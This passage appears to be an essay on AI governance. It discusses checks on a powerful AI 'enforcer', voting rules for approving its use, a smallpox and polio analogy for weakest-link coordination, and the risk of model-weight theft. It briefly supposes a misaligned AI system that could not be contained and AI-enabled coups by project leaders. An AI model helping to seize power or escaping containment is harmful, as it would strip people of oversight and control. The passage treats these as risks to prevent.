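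People who accept the need for a strong enforcer often suggest widening political control over it. For instance, a legislature could vote on the goals of the few permitted systems and place its own experts inside the project from the start, when a coup by the project's leaders would be easiest. Some add that even a single ruler might treat people well, because advanced AI would make it so cheap to give everyone a good life. The profile gives reasons to doubt similar hopes. People willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, and a ruler who could never lose power would have no need to keep earlier promises.

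Dividing control can also block urgent action. Suppose two officials must both approve any use of the enforcer's powers. Each independently has a 10% chance of supporting an abuse and a 10% chance of wrongly blocking an urgently needed action. Compared with one official deciding alone, the chance of an abuse falls from 10% to 1%, but the chance that nothing happens in an emergency rises from 10% to 19%. If three such officials decide by majority, both chances are about 3%, so a majority rule is better here than giving everyone a veto. But this calculation no longer applies if one president appoints all three and can dismiss them, because they may then approve the same abuse together.

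### Whether a weakest-link condition makes a problem hopeless

Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem. When the World Health Organization intensified its campaign in 1967, the disease was infecting 10 million or more people a year. A country that had eliminated it still had to vaccinate against it, because one traveller could bring it back. Eradication therefore depended on the last country where the virus survived, Somalia, where the last natural case occurred in October 1977. The organisation declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

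The campaign didn't need every country to succeed alone, because richer countries sent vaccine, money and staff to the places where the disease persisted. Under the weakest-link rule, that is where extra effort should go. The campaign also didn't need to vaccinate everybody, because health workers looked for each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. They were containing failures as well as preventing them.

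AI lacks most of the features that made smallpox eradication possible. Smallpox had no animal host and its rash was easy to recognise, whereas a developer can conceal a training run and copies of a model can be anywhere. Almost nobody in the last affected countries wanted to keep the disease, but developers profit from powerful AI and usurpers want to use it. A missed outbreak could still be contained the following week, which might not be true of a misaligned system or a successful coup. The eradication campaign could also finish, whereas the number of actors able to build a given AI system keeps growing as costs fall, so success has to be repeated each year with more of them.

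In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the virus infected and killed a photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England. Other laboratories then destroyed their samples or sent them away, until only one in the United States and one in Russia officially kept any. Model weights pose a similar problem wherever they are stored, except that a thief can make any number of copies.

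Polio shows that a problem's difficulty depends not only on its condition but also on how easily others can find and help the weakest link. Eradicating polio also requires success in every country, and wild polio was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025, despite effective vaccines and an eradication campaign that began in 1988. Most infections cause no symptoms, which makes outbreaks harder to find, and fighting and distrust have kept vaccinators away from some children.

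The profile gives some reason for optimism about preventing power grabs, because most people who are already powerful would lose if somebody else took control. A politician or executive who doubts that he would win a struggle for power therefore has reason to accept limits on himself in exchange for limits on his rivals. This works best while nobody is confident of winning, so such limits are probably easier to agree on now than after one project pulls far ahead. But the profile also describes the problem as so neglected, with only a few dozen people working on it, that nobody yet knows how solvable it is.

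A leading-actor condition can also be hard to meet, because careful followers can't make up for an unwilling leader, and the leader is likely to be the hardest actor to influence. The last countries with smallpox were poor and mostly welcomed help, but a leading AI company has plenty of money, and its government may regard it as a national asset. If Trump's opposition to international regulation continues, other governments will have few ways to constrain the American companies that currently lead. A careless follower may be easier to influence, since it is more likely to depend on others for chips, money or access to customers.
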